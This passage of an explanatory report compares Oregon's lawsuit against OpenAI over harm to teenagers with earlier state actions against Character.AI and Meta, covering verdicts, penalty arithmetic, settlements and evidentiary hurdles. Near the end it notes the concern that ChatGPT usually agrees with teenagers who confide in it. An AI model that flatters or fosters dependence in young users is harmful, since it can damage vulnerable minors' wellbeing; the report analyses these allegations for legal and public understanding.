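The products differ in ways that matter for the claims about design. Character.AI offers characters for people to befriend or roleplay with, so emotional attachment is a large part of its appeal. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures help OpenAI argue that it did not build ChatGPT to create dependence. They don't rule out serious harm to a minority, since a low average could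 include a few teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, but Kentucky later sued the company over its past conduct. OpenAI is in a similar position with ChatGPT for Teens, though Oregon also says the new protections don't work. Kentucky does not appear to have won a ruling on whether Character.AI broke the law, so its case does not show that a state can win such a suit.

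### New Mexico's verdict against Meta

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta is stronger evidence that states can win. The state accused the company of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram while children on the platforms were exposed to sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had made misleading statements and engaged in unconscionable practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties, and the company said it would appeal.

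The verdict covered both theories that Oregon appears to be using under the UTPA. New Mexico's investigators set up accounts in the names of fictional minors, so the verdict also shows that a jury can accept evidence from people posing as children. OpenAI will probably criticise Common Sense Media's tests for using adults who pretended to be teenagers, but the New Mexico result suggests that this criticism may not be enough by itself.

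The New Mexico jury's total of $375 million equals 75,000 violations at the state's maximum penalty of $5,000 each. One juror said afterwards that the jury had compromised on an estimate of how many teenagers were affected and then applied the full penalty. The same number of violations at Oregon's maximum would come to $1.875 billion, close to the $2.035 billion Oregon is seeking.

Oregon's figure is not a safe prediction of what the state will win. OPB and Megaw describe it as damages, which are harder to win than penalties, and an Oregon judge could set any penalties far below the maximum. In New Mexico, the state's lawyers asked for far more than the jury awarded.

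*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* gives a different figure, reporting in its summary that the states' approach "won $942 million from Meta". It is unconfirmed whether that amount includes the New Mexico verdict. The New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties but left the state's public nuisance claim to a judge, so a later order could have increased the total.

### The $18 billion settlement with Meta

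In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to Levy. Chat GPT Is Eating the World gives the total as $16.7 billion. The $18 billion figure is better supported because it comes from the Associated Press. The totals might differ because only one includes legal fees or states that joined late, but this is unconfirmed.

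Oregon's share, a little over $125 million, is about 0.7% of $18 billion, although the state has about 1.3% of the US population. Dividing the money strictly by population would have given Oregon roughly $225 million. The states may have used another formula, or part of the $18 billion may have gone to other recipients. The size of a national settlement therefore doesn't reliably predict what one state will receive.

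Oregon wants about 16 times as much from OpenAI as it received from Meta. Some gap is normal because plaintiffs usually settle for less than they first demand. But Oregon settled with Meta only after the states had collected internal documents and taken the company to trial, while its case against OpenAI has barely started.

OpenAI can see from Meta's settlement that the states are prepared to go to trial, and both sides can use it as a model for an agreement that combines payments with product changes. Oregon's lawyers also gained experience with expert witnesses on children's mental health, some of whom may be useful again. The settlement does not bind OpenAI or decide any legal question.

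### From social media to chatbots

The Meta cases are most relevant to Oregon's claim that OpenAI misled parents, because the state can argue deception without proving that chatbots affect teenagers in the same way as Instagram. Oregon may also have a stronger position on Section 230 than the states that sued Meta, because OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's answers.

Proving what the company knew could be harder in Oregon's case than in the states' lawsuits against Meta. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released thousands of internal documents in 2021, two years before the states sued, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Some of OpenAI's own staff have criticized it, but Oregon's public evidence consists mostly of outside tests and the company's own publications. Discovery could produce research like Meta's, or it could show that OpenAI never did any. A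 lack of research would weaken the claim that OpenAI knew it was hurting children, though it could support a claim that the company was careless.

The addiction argument against Meta applies least well to OpenAI. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has an obvious reason to keep a teenager scrolling. OpenAI earns much of its revenue from subscriptions, which don't bring in more when a subscriber talks for longer, and it pays for the computing power used in each answer. If Oregon adopted Florida's theory that OpenAI wants conversations as training data, it would need evidence that this motive influenced ChatGPT's design, which the documents from the Meta litigation can't provide.

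Research on social media can't supply the missing evidence either. A study that finds people are harmed by comparing themselves with other people's photographs doesn't show how confiding in a chatbot that usually agrees affects a teenager. The possible benefits differ too, since ChatGPT can explain algebra or suggest that a frightened child talk to a parent.
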